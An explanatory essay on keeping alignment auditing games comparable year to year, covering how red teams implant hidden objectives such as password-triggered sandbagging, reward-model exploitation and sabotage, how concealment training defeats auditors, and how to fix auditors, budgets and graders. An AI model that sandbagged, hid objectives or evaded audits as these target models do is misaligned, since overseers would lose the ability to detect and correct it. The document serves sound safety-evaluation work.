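# Keeping the difficulty of auditing games comparable from year to year

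## What an auditing game measures and why its scores drift

An auditing game tests methods for finding hidden faults in AI models. A red team deliberately trains a secret objective or behaviour into a language model. The altered model is called the target model, or "model organism" in much of the literature. Auditors, who may be people or AI agents, then investigate it and try to identify what the red team trained into it, without being told. Because the red team knows the right answer, an organiser can mark the auditors right or wrong, which is impossible with an ordinary model whose faults nobody knows. The success rate is the share of audits that end in a correct identification.

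Several research groups have run such games since 2025, and an obvious next step is to hold one every year and track the scores. Rising scores would be good evidence that auditing methods are improving only if the targets stayed about equally hard to audit, and there is little reason to expect that. The underlying models get larger, and red teams find new ways to implant behaviours and learn which tools the auditors favour. The organisers therefore have to keep the difficulty steady or measure how much it changed.

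### How a game runs

Rules differ considerably from game to game. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a game with unusually explicit rules. The UK AI Security Institute ran it to test whether auditors could catch sandbagging, which is when a model scores below its real ability on a test. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two of them underperformed on certain tests unless the input contained a password. The other three were benign, but the red team had trained odd habits into two of those, such as piling up double negatives, to try to draw false accusations.

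The auditors, also three or four people, received the models and their test transcripts. They did not know which models were sandbagging or how the red team had trained them, and the rules forbade them from working out which original model each one came from. They could compare each target with a weaker model they knew to be benign. They had 160 person-hours for a first phase and 80 more for a second, in which they could also train the targets. A referee enforced the information barriers and judged the final report. To win outright, the auditors had to assign each sandbagger at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and each benign model at most 50%, and to support every accusation with evidence that the referee rated at least 4 out of 7 for legibility. They lost, classifying one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second.

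Other organisers set different tasks. In *Who's the Evil Twin?* (Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues, 2025), auditors have to pick which of two similar models was trained on harmful data. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), an auditor at the AI developer Anthropic had to sort five models into saboteurs and benign ones. In still other games, the auditor has to describe the hidden behaviour in words. Random guessing wins the two-model game half the time and sorts five models correctly about one time in 32, but it almost never identifies an unknown objective. A 60% success rate in one of these games is therefore barely comparable to a 60% success rate in another.

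### What the auditors can look at

A language model uses a very large collection of numbers, called weights, to predict what comes next in a text. Developers set the weights by training the model on enormous amounts of text. Red teams usually implant a behaviour by fine-tuning, which is a further, much shorter round of training on a chosen set of examples. If the examples are thousands of conversations in which an assistant flatters its user, the weights shift until the model flatters too. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes as it turns an input into an output. They change with every word, while the weights stay the same from one prompt to the next.

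Black-box tools use only the target's inputs and outputs. With them, an auditor can question the target, read its transcripts, or write the first words of its reply and see how it continues. White-box tools read or change the target's activations or weights. The AI Security Institute treats further training of the target as a third type, although it also requires access to the weights.

A sparse autoencoder, a typical white-box tool, is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a small set of active "features". An activation is a long list of numbers, most of which have no obvious meaning on their own. Each feature, however, tends to respond to a recognisable kind of text, so it can be given a plain-language label. An auditor can then see which features are active while the target answers a question.

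A success rate describes an auditor and its tools together. To judge a single tool, researchers measure uplift, the change in success rate when the same auditor is also given that tool. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure and also gives a reason for caution about it. The researchers gave an AI agent three white-box tools, including sparse autoencoders, that had helped in earlier auditing games, and had it predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. These behaviours had turned up in the models' ordinary responses rather than being implanted. None of the tools did better than reading the transcript alone. The task may partly explain this, since predicting the effect of an edit differs from discovering an unknown objective. Even so, a rising score in auditing games is evidence about implanted behaviours, and extending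 it to faults that arise by themselves requires further argument.

### The 2025 game and the trouble with replaying it

The idea of an auditing game goes back to Chris Olah, who researches interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. In his version, one researcher tampers with an image classifier so that it labels, say, pictures containing both a dog and a cat as rifles. A second researcher has to diagnose the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the errors. In 2021 Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, proposed playing the game on language models, with an attacker, an auditor and a judge, and then training a language model to do the auditor's job. Hubinger's auditor would see neither the training data nor the original model.

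Anthropic ran the best-known game in March 2025. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a target to exploit the quirks of reward models, which are automated graders that score a model's answers during training. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) outlines the training method. Marks's team first trained the target on invented documents describing 52 such quirks, then on answers that exploited them. They also trained it to keep this objective secret.

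Marks and colleagues reported that three of four blinded teams found the hidden objective. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and that the team without that access failed. One team's failure is limited evidence, since that team may have been weaker or unlucky. But under Hubinger's rules, none of the four teams would have had the training data, and the same target might well have produced a much worse score.

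People can play a given auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic wrote in July 2025 that human auditors also differ in skill, and that finding enough experts for a statistically meaningful result is close to impossible. Taylor and colleagues had the same problem, and say that ten target models and a single team of auditors are too few to estimate a detection rate.

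AI auditors avoid this problem. An organiser can start any number of copies of an agent from an identical state, and no copy remembers what an earlier one found. Averaging over many runs gives a usable success rate, and a second batch with one more tool gives the uplift from that tool. Anthropic's investigating agent solved the March 2025 game in 13% of single runs. The company developed the agent on the same game that it used for testing, so that figure may overstate the agent's ability. It also reports that its agents sometimes fail where a person would not, for example by losing track of a long investigation. An agent's success rate is therefore repeatable, but it is an imperfect estimate of what a human team would achieve. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, a post about a newer white-box tool, reused the game in May 2026 with a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 as the target.

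### What a success rate depends on

At least nine things feed into a success rate:

- the auditor
- its tools
- its budget and its access to the target
- the hidden behaviour
- the implanting method
- the base model that the red team started from
- any training to conceal the behaviour
- the comparison models
- the scoring rule

Most of these have already moved results in published work.

The result of the sabotage game depended on the auditor. A human researcher working with the output of Petri, an automated auditing agent, sorted all five models correctly within two hours. Petri's own summaries and average scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. The evidence against the other two was in individual transcripts, and averaging over about 2,100 of them hid it. Results can also depend on the background material an automated auditor receives. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports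 this for audits of coding agents in which Petri received different material, such as sample transcripts or a library of codebases to browse.

In the sandbagging game, the auditors ran out of time before they could try their best method on every model and test. That method was to train the target on one correct demonstration. Taylor and colleagues judge from later analysis that it would probably have caught the second sandbagger and cleared one more benign model. With a few more days and the same tools, the auditors might have classified four models correctly instead of two.

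Auditing results can vary widely with the hidden behaviour alone. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, ran an auditing agent on a collection of 56 target models. With the same basic chat access throughout, the agent identified one behaviour in 60 of 64 runs and another in 17 of 64. Targets that show a behaviour equally strongly can still differ in difficulty. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, implanted the same behaviours by seven training methods and tuned the training so that the resulting models showed each behaviour about equally often. They still found large differences in how easily white-box tools could reveal the behaviour, and these differences also depended on the base model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, likewise found that targets with similar rates of the behaviour can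 give different auditing results when their training recipes differ.

Concealment training has a large effect of its own. An automated questioner readily got the replica of the March 2025 target to reveal its objective before that training, but almost never did afterwards. A rebuilt target can also respond differently from the original to the same technique. Having the model complete a third-person passage about "the assistant", a black-box technique, exposed the reward-model quirks in 11.4% of samples from the original but revealed almost nothing on the replica. Sheshadri and colleagues built the replica from a different base model, Llama 3.3 70B, and also replaced part of the original training recipe, so their result doesn't show which change was responsible.

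Comparison models are easy to overlook as a source of difficulty because they aren't what the auditors are looking for. The two benign models in the sabotage game misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do, and their generally erratic behavior masked the saboteurs. Treutlein and colleagues say that Petri would have succeeded without human help, with the same agent and saboteurs, if the comparison had been with the released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

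Whether auditors appear to have improved can depend on the scoring rule. In the sandbagging game, the auditors failed in both phases under the rule for an outright win, but their score counted model by model doubled from 20% to 40%. One of the two correct verdicts in the second phase was a 49% credence on a benign model, one percentage point inside the limit. Scores for written answers depend just as much on the rule. The AuditBench agent submits ten guesses and succeeds if any of them is right, which is far more lenient than requiring a single answer.

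When several of these things change from one year to the next, the score can move in the opposite direction from the quality of the tools. In the first year of an invented series with 20 targets a year, the red team makes 15 targets by a method that leaves the behaviour easy to find and 5 by a method that hides it well. The auditors identify 12 of the easy targets and 1 of the hard ones, or 13 of 20 (65%). In the second year, better tools let them identify every easy target and 40% of the hard ones. But the red team now prefers the harder method and makes 5 easy targets and 15 hard ones. The auditors identify 5 easy targets and 6 hard ones, so the published score falls to 11 of 20 (55%).

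On the first year's mix, the new tools would have found 17 of 20. The old tools found 80% of easy targets and 20% of hard ones, so on the second year's mix they would have found 7 of 20, or 35%. The ten-point fall therefore combines a 30-point loss from harder targets with a 20-point gain from better tools. The two published scores are not enough to calculate either figure. Someone has to run last year's auditor, with last year's tools, on this year's targets.

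## Choosing what the yearly score should track

People who read a yearly auditing score usually want to know one of three things: how much better today's auditors do than earlier ones on the same targets (auditor progress), how often today's auditors catch the targets that today's red teams make (the current balance), or how much interpretability tools help auditors (the uplift). Auditor progress can be large in a year when the balance stays level and the uplift shrinks, so a single percentage can't represent all three.

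### Old and new auditors on old and new targets

Suppose a series runs in 2026 and again in 2028, and the organisers have kept the 2026 auditors and the 2026 targets in working order. They can then run four sets of audits. With invented figures, the success rates might be:

| | 2026 targets | 2028 targets |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 auditors | 40% | 15% |
| 2028 auditors | 70% | 40% |

The 2028 auditors beat the 2026 auditors by 30 points on the old targets and by 25 points on the new ones. The new targets were also harder, by 25 points for the old auditors and 30 for the new, perhaps because red teams had learned which tools to expect. These two changes cancel exactly, so a series that only runs current auditors on current targets would show 40% in both years, and most readers would conclude that auditing had not improved.

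The 40% at the bottom right is the current balance between auditors and red teams. It matters to someone who has to audit a model in 2028 and expects the concealment that 2028 red teams can produce. Comparing the 70% at the bottom left with the 40% above it shows how much auditors improved on unchanged targets. The 15% at the top right measures how hard the new targets are for auditors of known ability. It is also what the 2028 headline score would have been if auditing had not improved.

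The two headline figures include neither the new auditors' 70% on the old targets nor the old auditors' 15% on the new targets, so the organisers have to run both tests. The first test alone would show a 30-point gain, but it wouldn't show whether the new auditors are more skilled or have just learned the habits of the 2026 red team. If the 2026 auditors would also have scored 40% on the 2028 targets, the new auditors have no advantage against current targets. The organisers have to test the old auditors on the new targets to find out.

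Researchers who evolve competing computer programs ran into the same difficulty long ago. Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, call plots of success against contemporary opponents "effectively meaningless", because the opponents change from one point on the plot to the next. A headline auditing score does measure the current balance between the two sides, so that criticism is too harsh for it, but the criticism is fair when people read the score as a measure of progress. Biologists deal with the problem by holding one side fixed. *The evolution of bacterial resistance against bacteriophages in the horse chestnut phyllosphere* describes "time-shift" experiments, in which researchers store bacteria and the viruses that infect them, then test each against opponents from the past and the future. Testing pairs from the same date would probably show little change, since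 each side's adaptations offset the other's.

Organisers can also reuse AI auditors and target models in later years, as long as someone preserves access to the weights. They can't keep a human team unchanged, so in practice the 15% has to come from a reference auditor, an AI agent that they leave unchanged and run again each year. The 70% has a different weakness, because a 2028 model may have been trained on descriptions of the 2026 targets. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues reused the reward-model target from March 2025 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), and they chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it had no knowledge of the paper describing that game.

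A third round makes nine cells, five of them new. Statistical linking can reduce the number of cells the organisers have to run, but it still needs some auditors or targets to appear in more than one year. The old targets are worth keeping in any case. Simione and Nolfi (2019) point out that long-term progress against competitors need not mean progress against both old and new ones, and that competitive evolution experiments usually end up cycling, with similar strategies disappearing and returning. Red teams and auditors read each other's papers, so they should cycle less than blind evolution. Still, a red team in 2030 could revive a 2026 technique after auditors had dropped the tool that caught it.

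Even a complete grid can be hard to interpret. Of 22 published grids that Cartlidge and Bullock found, 8 showed steady progress and 4 showed none. The other 10 were patchy, which could come from cycling or random drift. An organiser with a patchy grid would have to look at which behaviours the auditors missed.

### Uplift depends on the baseline

Uplift seems to avoid these problems within a single year, because the auditor with the tool and the auditor without it face the same targets, but comparing uplift between years is much riskier. Karvonen and colleagues used uplift because it let them compare tools without knowing the best score anyone could reach.

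Changing the mix of targets can reverse whether tools appear to help. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues trained some targets on documents describing the hidden behaviour and others on conversations demonstrating it, and gave each a weaker or stronger form of concealment training. On document-trained targets with the weaker concealment, five white-box tools raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On conversation-trained targets with the stronger concealment, the same tools lowered it by an average of 3.8 points. If a yearly series moved from the easier targets to the harder ones, interpretability tools would appear to have gone from useful to harmful, even though the tools had not changed.

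An extra tool can lower an agent's success rate, even though the agent is free to ignore it. One of the white-box tools pushes the target's activations towards honesty. With this tool in use, targets often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted effort on false leads. The agent's overall success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%.

An unchanged white-box tool can also lose its uplift when auditors gain another tool. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested a natural language autoencoder, which turns an activation into a plain-language description. Agents with this tool could find the root cause of the target's misbehaviour without seeing any training data. But when agents could search the part of the training data that contained the invented documents about reward models, search alone worked well and the autoencoder added nothing.

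For the same reason, organisers have to state the baseline for uplift. The strongest tools in AuditBench were black-box tools that use a second model to write many varied prompts for the target. The best of them raised the agent's score from 35.5% with plain chat to 58.0%. White-box tools did worse than these even where they helped most. A white-box tool could therefore show a decent uplift over plain chat and still be a poor choice for an auditor who has the better black-box tools.

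Uplift is hardest to interpret when the baseline is near zero. Suppose a tool raises the success rate from 3% to 15% on one year's targets, and from 40% to 52% on another's. Both gains are 12 points, but the tool multiplies the success rate by 5 in the harder year and by only 1.3 in the easier one. If we count failures instead, the gain is larger in the easier year, when the tool removes 20% of the misses (60 down to 48 per hundred audits), compared with about 12% in the harder year (97 down to 85).

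None of these is the one correct measure. A twelve-point rise means twelve more hidden behaviours found per hundred audits, which is probably what someone paying for audits cares about. The ratio sounds more impressive, but it can change greatly with a few successes more or less in the baseline. In 100 audits, a 3% baseline is three successes. If luck had made it one or five, the same 15% would be a fifteenfold or threefold rise instead of fivefold.

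*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting randomised trials in medicine, asks for both absolute and relative effects on yes-or-no outcomes. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials* explains that relative effects are generally steadier across different baselines, but reporting them alone leads people to overstate effects on rare outcomes. An auditing series should also report both, along with the two success rates behind them. It shouldn't assume the relative effect will be steady, because AuditBench's white-box tools helped on some targets and hurt on others.

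In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), AI assistance raised the share of human auditors' probes that made a model fail from a low baseline of 4.0% to 14.2%, an increase of about ten percentage points, or more than threefold. Of the 71 auditors, 30 improved, 6 got worse, and 35 had no successes with or without assistance. For those 35, the test cannot show whether the help was worthless or fell just short. An auditing game has the same problem if the success rate on most targets is 0%, and it cannot register improvement if the rate on most targets is 100%.

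### Marks's proposal for a standard metric

Marks (2025), in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, argued that researchers could organise the whole field around a score of this kind. Sam Marks, the first author of the study behind the March 2025 game, wrote the essay that August, after Anthropic had published its auditing agents. The essay begins by contrasting alignment auditing with other machine-learning research. People who design reinforcement-learning algorithms try to raise the average reward in standard environments, and people who work on efficiency try to raise throughput. These measures are imperfect, but researchers agree that improving them usually counts as progress.

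Alignment research has no such measure, and Marks thinks this hurts the field because newcomers don't know what to work on, nobody can tell which research directions are working, and researchers defer to a few prominent people. Marks proposed that an auditing researcher's job is to "build tools which increase auditing agent performance" on a suite of standard testbeds. For example, someone with a method for finding differences between two models would give it to an agent and see whether the agent won more often.

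A major limitation of the proposal was that there was only one high-quality target for open-ended audits at the time. Marks also conceded that testbeds "will likely need to evolve alongside AI development", because new capabilities, architectures and training processes may change which games are informative. The more cautious claim was that auditing performance "has the right shape to be a progress metric".

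The concession about testbeds matters for a yearly series. A researcher comparing two tools this month only needs both to face the same testbed, but someone comparing 2026 with 2028 loses the fixed targets as soon as the testbed changes, and is left with only the current balance. Adding new targets without retiring the old ones avoids this problem, and building them is becoming less work. Marks estimated that the March 2025 target took 8 to 12 months of one person's full-time work, and that a similar one would now take 1.5 to 3 months. AuditBench, which Marks co-wrote, has since added many more targets.

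American school testing uses a similar arrangement. According to the National Assessment Governing Board, when officials redesigned the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), they kept a reduced version of the original test running beside the new one. This "long-term trend" test has changed relatively little since the early 1970s, while the main test follows changes in what schools teach. According to NAEP, results from the two cannot be compared directly, though comparing their patterns over time may be informative. An auditing series could likewise keep a small, stable set of targets to measure auditor progress and a separate, changing set to measure the current balance, and publish a separate trend line for each.

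In the comments on *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected to the idea of a numbers-go-up science. Ngo argued that great science produces new concepts that can't be compared with the old ones on a common scale, and that the bigger the advance, the harder it is to specify beforehand which problems it should solve. If physicists after Galileo had agreed on a number to improve, Ngo argued, they would have missed most of what followed, because they could not have known which numbers mattered. Ngo also thinks a bad metric is worse than none because it misleads people, and wants junior researchers to try to understand misalignment better than anyone else does instead of optimising a proxy that someone else designed.

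Marks agreed that bad metrics are worse than none, but said the proposal was for one particular metric, not metrics in general, and wanted to hear what was wrong with that one. Marks also argued that Ngo's reasoning counts against naming any concrete problem in advance, with or without a number attached. Solving a problem that nobody else can solve is a good way to show that an insight is real, as the physicists who built the atomic bomb did in 1945.

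For a yearly series, Marks has the stronger argument, because an organiser can publish a score without telling every researcher to pursue it. But Ngo's worry about proxies is legitimate, and Karvonen and colleagues' null result on naturally occurring behaviours supports it. Marks had warned about techniques that work only on deliberately altered models, and suggested also testing auditors on released models whose faults were discovered later, such as the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew for flattering its users.

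Published metrics are also under growing pressure. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes five AI agents that worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to improve benchmark scores for fixing alignment failures. A separate evaluator protected the held-out data. Marks observed that human researchers could game measures such as average reward but rarely bother. That is less reassuring when agents can try one method after another against a leaderboard.

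Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, doubts that average scores are the right measure to track. Roger expects most methods to score close to 0% or close to 100% on any given target, and therefore values finding targets on which every existing method fails, and then techniques that work on them. On this view, raising an agent's score from 50% to 60% matters little. Marks gives more weight to the continuous score.

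AuditBench has examples of both patterns. On one target that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with plain chat and in 15 of 16 with the best black-box tools. With sparse autoencoders it succeeded in 8 of 16, a large gain over plain chat, although sparse autoencoders did poorly on average across all targets. A series can accommodate Roger's view with little extra work by listing the targets that auditors solved for the first time that year alongside the average score.

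### Which number for which decision

A funder deciding whether auditing research is producing results needs a measure of auditor progress on both old and new targets. In the two-by-two example, a funder who saw only the flat headline score might cut a field that had gained 25 points against the hardest targets available. The gain on new targets deserves more weight, since auditors may have tuned their methods to the old ones. For a decision about interpretability, the funder needs the uplift over the best black-box toolkit, reported separately for each type of target. The funder should also ask whether people or AI agents were using the tools. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, noted in reply to Marks that a tool may help an AI agent a great deal by saving it effort, yet barely help people, who could have worked harder instead.

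A developer deciding whether to trust an audit before releasing a model needs the current balance. After a real audit, nobody can check whether the auditors caught everything, as Anthropic noted in its July 2025 post *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. A success rate from a game substitutes for that check, so using the wrong cell of the table can mislead the developer. Suppose a developer thinks a new model has a 10% chance of having a hidden fault, and that faultless models always pass. If auditors catch 40% of such faults, a clean audit lowers the chance to about 6%. A developer who mistakenly used the 70% rate from the old targets would estimate about 3%, half the true risk.

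Even the 40% applies only if real faults are about as hard to find as the red team's. Anthropic ran its sabotage game to learn whether its audits would notice a model working against the company, but did not train the saboteurs to hide their sabotage or evade the auditors. Success in that game is therefore little evidence that the audits would catch a model that does hide. Greenblatt's largest concern was similar. Current models are bad at keeping secrets, so provoking them into misbehaving works very well, but Greenblatt does not expect it to work on the systems that would be most dangerous. Sheshadri and colleagues say they don't know which of their training methods best matches the difficulty of future models, and recommend testing on many. For a release decision, the success rate on the hardest type of target is therefore a safer guide than the average over all types.

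## Keeping the auditor, the budget and the grading fixed

Keeping difficulty constant from year to year takes more than reusing the same target. Researchers have reused the March 2025 target, the model that exploits the quirks of reward models, several times. The auditor, its tools and the grading all changed between studies, so the success rates can't go on one trend line.

### One target, several scores

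In July 2025 Anthropic gave the game to an AI agent that could chat with the target, analyse its training data and use interpretability tools. A single run found the hidden objective 13% of the time. The agent tended to stick with an early hypothesis, so Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and added an outer loop that pooled their findings. The success rate on the same target rose to 42%.

More runs can produce a jump of that size without any improvement in auditing. If each run had an independent 13% chance of success, four runs would include at least one success about 43% of the time, and ten runs about 75%. Real pooling does worse than this formula, because copies of one agent probably get stuck on similar ideas and something has to pick the right answer out of several reports. But a series that recorded a single run one year and a pooled result the next would show a threefold improvement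 that came mostly from the extra runs.

Both figures come from an agent that Anthropic developed on this same game, so later agents that haven't been tuned on it are at a disadvantage.

In May 2026 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reused the target to test their natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in plain language. They gave an agent different combinations of conversation with the target, a sparse autoencoder, the new tool and a search over training data, and varied how much of that data the agent could search. Anthropic reports that without any training data, the agent succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the new tool and under 3% without it, even when the agent had other interpretability tools.

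| | July 2025 | May 2026, no training data |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor | Anthropic's first investigator agent | Claude Sonnet 4.6 running in Claude Code |
| Training data | Agent had tools to analyse it | Agent could not search it |
| Grader | Original rubric | Rubric with an added clause that credits more kinds of evidence |
| Success rate | 13% for a single run, 42% pooled | 12–15% with the new tool, under 3% without |

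The similar scores of 13% and, ten months later, 12–15% are almost no evidence of whether auditing improved, because the two agents worked under different conditions. The second agent had no training data, which earlier successes had relied on, and this should lower its score. It also had a newer model, different software around the model and a more generous grader, which probably raise the score. The sizes of these effects are unknown. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that their results are "not directly comparable" with the July ones because the auditor model and its software differ.

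The comparison within the May study is much better because the agent and the grader stayed the same. The agent went from under 3% to at least 12% when it got the new tool. However, the researchers who set up the tool knew what the auditor was supposed to find. A language model processes text through a sequence of layers, and they trained the tool on a layer just before the middle, where earlier research on this same target had located a feature for reward-model bias. Versions trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through often mentioned individual quirks but never reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose.

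A tool can change from one year to the next while keeping the same name. In July 2025, agents could win with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the target, but they failed with one trained on a corpus that left out the invented documents about reward models. The sparse autoencoder in the May 2026 study was trained only on generic data and gave no reliable benefit. A chart of "uplift from sparse autoencoders" would show a decline that came from the autoencoder's training data.

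Outside organisers have a further problem, because a series can treat a target as the same only if its weights are the same, and the version of this target that they can download is the replica on Llama 3.3 70B. Besides the third-person technique, Sheshadri and colleagues tried having the replica write the user's side of a conversation. This had exposed the quirks in 1.2% of samples from the original but exposed almost nothing on the replica. That result is weak evidence of a difference, because they took only 100 samples per technique, and a true rate of 1.2% would produce no successes in about 30% of such tests. The third-person result is strong evidence, since a true rate of 11.4% would almost never give zero in 100 samples.

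### When a person and an agent audit together

In Anthropic's sabotage game of January 2026, Sam Bowman used Petri's output to identify correctly which of the five models were saboteurs, while Petri alone exposed only one of the three. The result therefore depends on whether the auditor is Petri alone or Petri with a person reading its output. Bowman, who does a similar job in Anthropic's real pre-release audits, put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

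A yearly series could record either result, but it can repeat only the one that doesn't depend on a human auditor, because next year's human auditor will be either someone else or Bowman with another year of practice.

Treutlein and colleagues report that Petri's summaries of individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage, but averaging then hid it. Bowman recovered the evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for concerning behaviour, and found scores for bizarre behaviour especially useful. If a later version of Petri passed its worst transcripts up to the final report, it might catch all three saboteurs without having provoked any more sabotage. How an auditor combines its evidence can raise its score, as pooling did for the July 2025 agents, or lower it, as averaging did here, so an organiser who wants a fixed auditor has to fix that step too.

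Treutlein and colleagues write that better-behaved comparison models would have made finding the saboteurs "trivial". Petri's scores mean little on their own because they depend on an arbitrary and deliberately provocative mix of prompts, so an auditor has to compare them with other models' scores. Two of the three saboteurs had average scores that did not stand out from those of the two benign models, which were erratic themselves. Adding ten more benign models of the same kind would only have made the estimate of the benign average more precise. Better-behaved models would have lowered that average enough for all three saboteurs to stand out.

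That easier game would also have been a slightly different test. The benign models were erratic too, so extra fine-tuning seems to raise these scores even when nobody trains for sabotage. If the comparison models were very clean, an auditor might win by noticing that a model had been through unusual training. An organiser who swaps in cleaner comparison models should therefore expect auditors' scores to rise, and treat the swap like a change of target.

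### Freezing a reference auditor

The metric proposed in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* works over several years only if at least one auditing agent stays the same. The safest choice for this reference auditor is a model with open weights, which anyone can download and keep. A company can update or withdraw a model it hosts, and an organiser who depended on that model could then no longer compare new results with those from earlier years.

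Keeping the auditor fixed requires freezing its scaffold, prompts, tool descriptions and sampling settings as well as saving the model's weights. The scaffold (or harness) is the software that gives the model its tools and manages its work. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured the scaffold's effect on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 tasks that AI agents carry out through a computer's command line. Under the standard time limits, changing the scaffold moved GPT 5.4's accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

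Software can also break even if nobody edits it. Buchanan and colleagues found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks, and in 12 of those, faults appeared after release because a software package, online service or web page had changed. Their remedy is to remove such dependencies or pin them to one version, and to rerun a known correct solution to check that it still passes. The organiser of an auditing game could run a similar check by keeping a scripted conversation that reliably exposes the hidden behaviour in a stored target, and replaying it before each round. If the conversation no longer exposes the behaviour, something in the setup has changed, and the organiser should find out what before running any audits.

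An auditor's prior knowledge of a game can also affect its result. Choosing Sonnet 4.6 because it had no knowledge of the March 2025 game was sensible, but this gets harder to repeat as newer models train on more recent text, and it can exclude the strongest auditors. A frozen model avoids the problem for games published after its training ended, provided it can't search the web. Buchanan and colleagues switched off web search when they evaluated the AI agents that check Terminal-Bench for faults, so that the agents couldn't look up faults users had already reported. A simple extra check is to give the auditor its instructions without access to the target and see whether it ever names the hidden objective, since any success would have to come from memory or a lucky guess.

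White-box tools are harder to keep fixed because they need retraining for each new base model. The simplest reference auditor therefore uses only black-box tools, and organisers can run a second version with white-box tools alongside it.

The main weakness of a frozen auditor is that new targets eventually become too hard for it. Once it succeeds on only 2% of them, its results no longer distinguish hard targets from much harder ones. Organisers should start with an auditor that succeeds on perhaps half of the current targets, and introduce a successor while the old one still scores well above zero. Both should audit the same targets for at least one round.

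### Fixing the budget, the access and the number of guesses

An unchanged auditor can still score differently if it has more time. On Terminal-Bench, more than half of all failed attempts ended because the agent ran out of time. Much of the apparent difference in ability between scaffolds was also due to speed. When Buchanan and colleagues extended the time limits to as much as 32 times the original, most of the 20-point gap between scaffolds disappeared for GPT 5.4, and a 30-point gap shrank to 5 points for the smaller GPT 5.4 mini.

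A limit on tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, is easier to reproduce than a limit on hours, because the same AI auditor works faster on a faster server. Any single limit is arbitrary, so it is better to record the success rate at several, such as one, four and sixteen times the standard budget. If the rate keeps climbing, the smaller budgets were holding the auditor back. If it levels off at 40%, the remaining targets are beyond that auditor's methods, as some Terminal-Bench tasks were for smaller models however long they had.

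The organiser has to list exactly what the auditor can open, because more access does not always make the game easier. In the May 2026 study, agents that could search only the pretraining data, which contained the invented documents, did better than agents that could search all the training data. The agents with full access assumed that the misbehaviour came from the later stages of training and mostly looked there. A rule such as "auditors may search the training data" would cover both conditions, even though they give quite different scores.

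The number of guesses should also stay fixed. Allowing ten guesses instead of one, as some games do, gives an auditor much of the advantage that Anthropic's agents got from pooling. Organisers can avoid choosing between the two by asking every auditor for a ranked list of guesses. They can then calculate one-guess and ten-guess scores from the same runs and compare either with an earlier year's.

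### Changing the grader

In the May 2026 study, Claude Opus 4.6 graded the written reports against a rubric. To win, a report had to establish that the target knew of its quirks as a documented flaw of reward models. The researchers found that the July 2025 grader gave too little credit to reports that established this from the target's internals instead of its training data, so they added a clause to credit such evidence. Two of them then graded 22 reports by hand, adjusted the rubric until the grader agreed with them, and froze the rubric for all the runs.

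The new clause seems fair, since the type of evidence behind an answer does not affect whether it is correct. But the clause also favours the tool under test, because a natural language autoencoder supplies evidence from the model's internals. Marking the same reports with both rubrics would show how much of the gain depends on the clause.

A set of 22 reports is also small for this purpose. Even perfect agreement on 22 fresh reports would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 13%, and the researchers had already tuned the rubric on these. Grading errors distort the results most when success is rare. If 6 of 200 reports (3%) are correct, a grader that accepts all 6 and wrongly accepts 5% of the others will count about 16 successes (8%).

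Organisers will sometimes need to change the grader, but they can still compare results across years if they keep the old reports and regrade them. Suppose last year's grader accepted 26 of 200 reports (13%), and this year's grader accepts 60 of 200 new ones (30%). The organisers run the new grader on last year's reports, and it accepts 40 of them (20%). Seven points of the apparent 17-point rise then come from the grader and ten from better auditing. Regrading takes little compute because nobody has to run the auditor or the target again.

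Regrading an old report can't recover what the report left out. An auditor that expected credit only for evidence from training data had little reason to describe what it saw in the activations, so organisers should store the full record of each investigation as well as the final report. The grader is usually an AI model, and the company that hosts it may retire it, so organisers also need a collection of hand-graded reports, with plenty of borderline cases. Each new grader should have to mark these correctly before it replaces the old one.

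### Running the old and new setups side by side

Researchers who test search engines worked out much of this decades ago. The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gave participants a new set of search questions each year from 1992. Scores on the main task fell in later years. Voorhees and Harman, in *The Text Retrieval Conferences (TRECs)*, attribute the fall to more realistic and difficult questions, and possibly to participants spreading their effort over more tasks.

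The yearly scores alone would have suggested that search engines had begun to get worse. Tests at Cornell University ruled this out. Researchers there had kept every yearly version of their own system, SMART, and ran all seven versions on all seven sets of questions. The newest version scored markedly higher than the oldest on every set, and effectiveness roughly doubled over the whole period. A search that returned three good documents in the top ten in 1992 would now probably return six.

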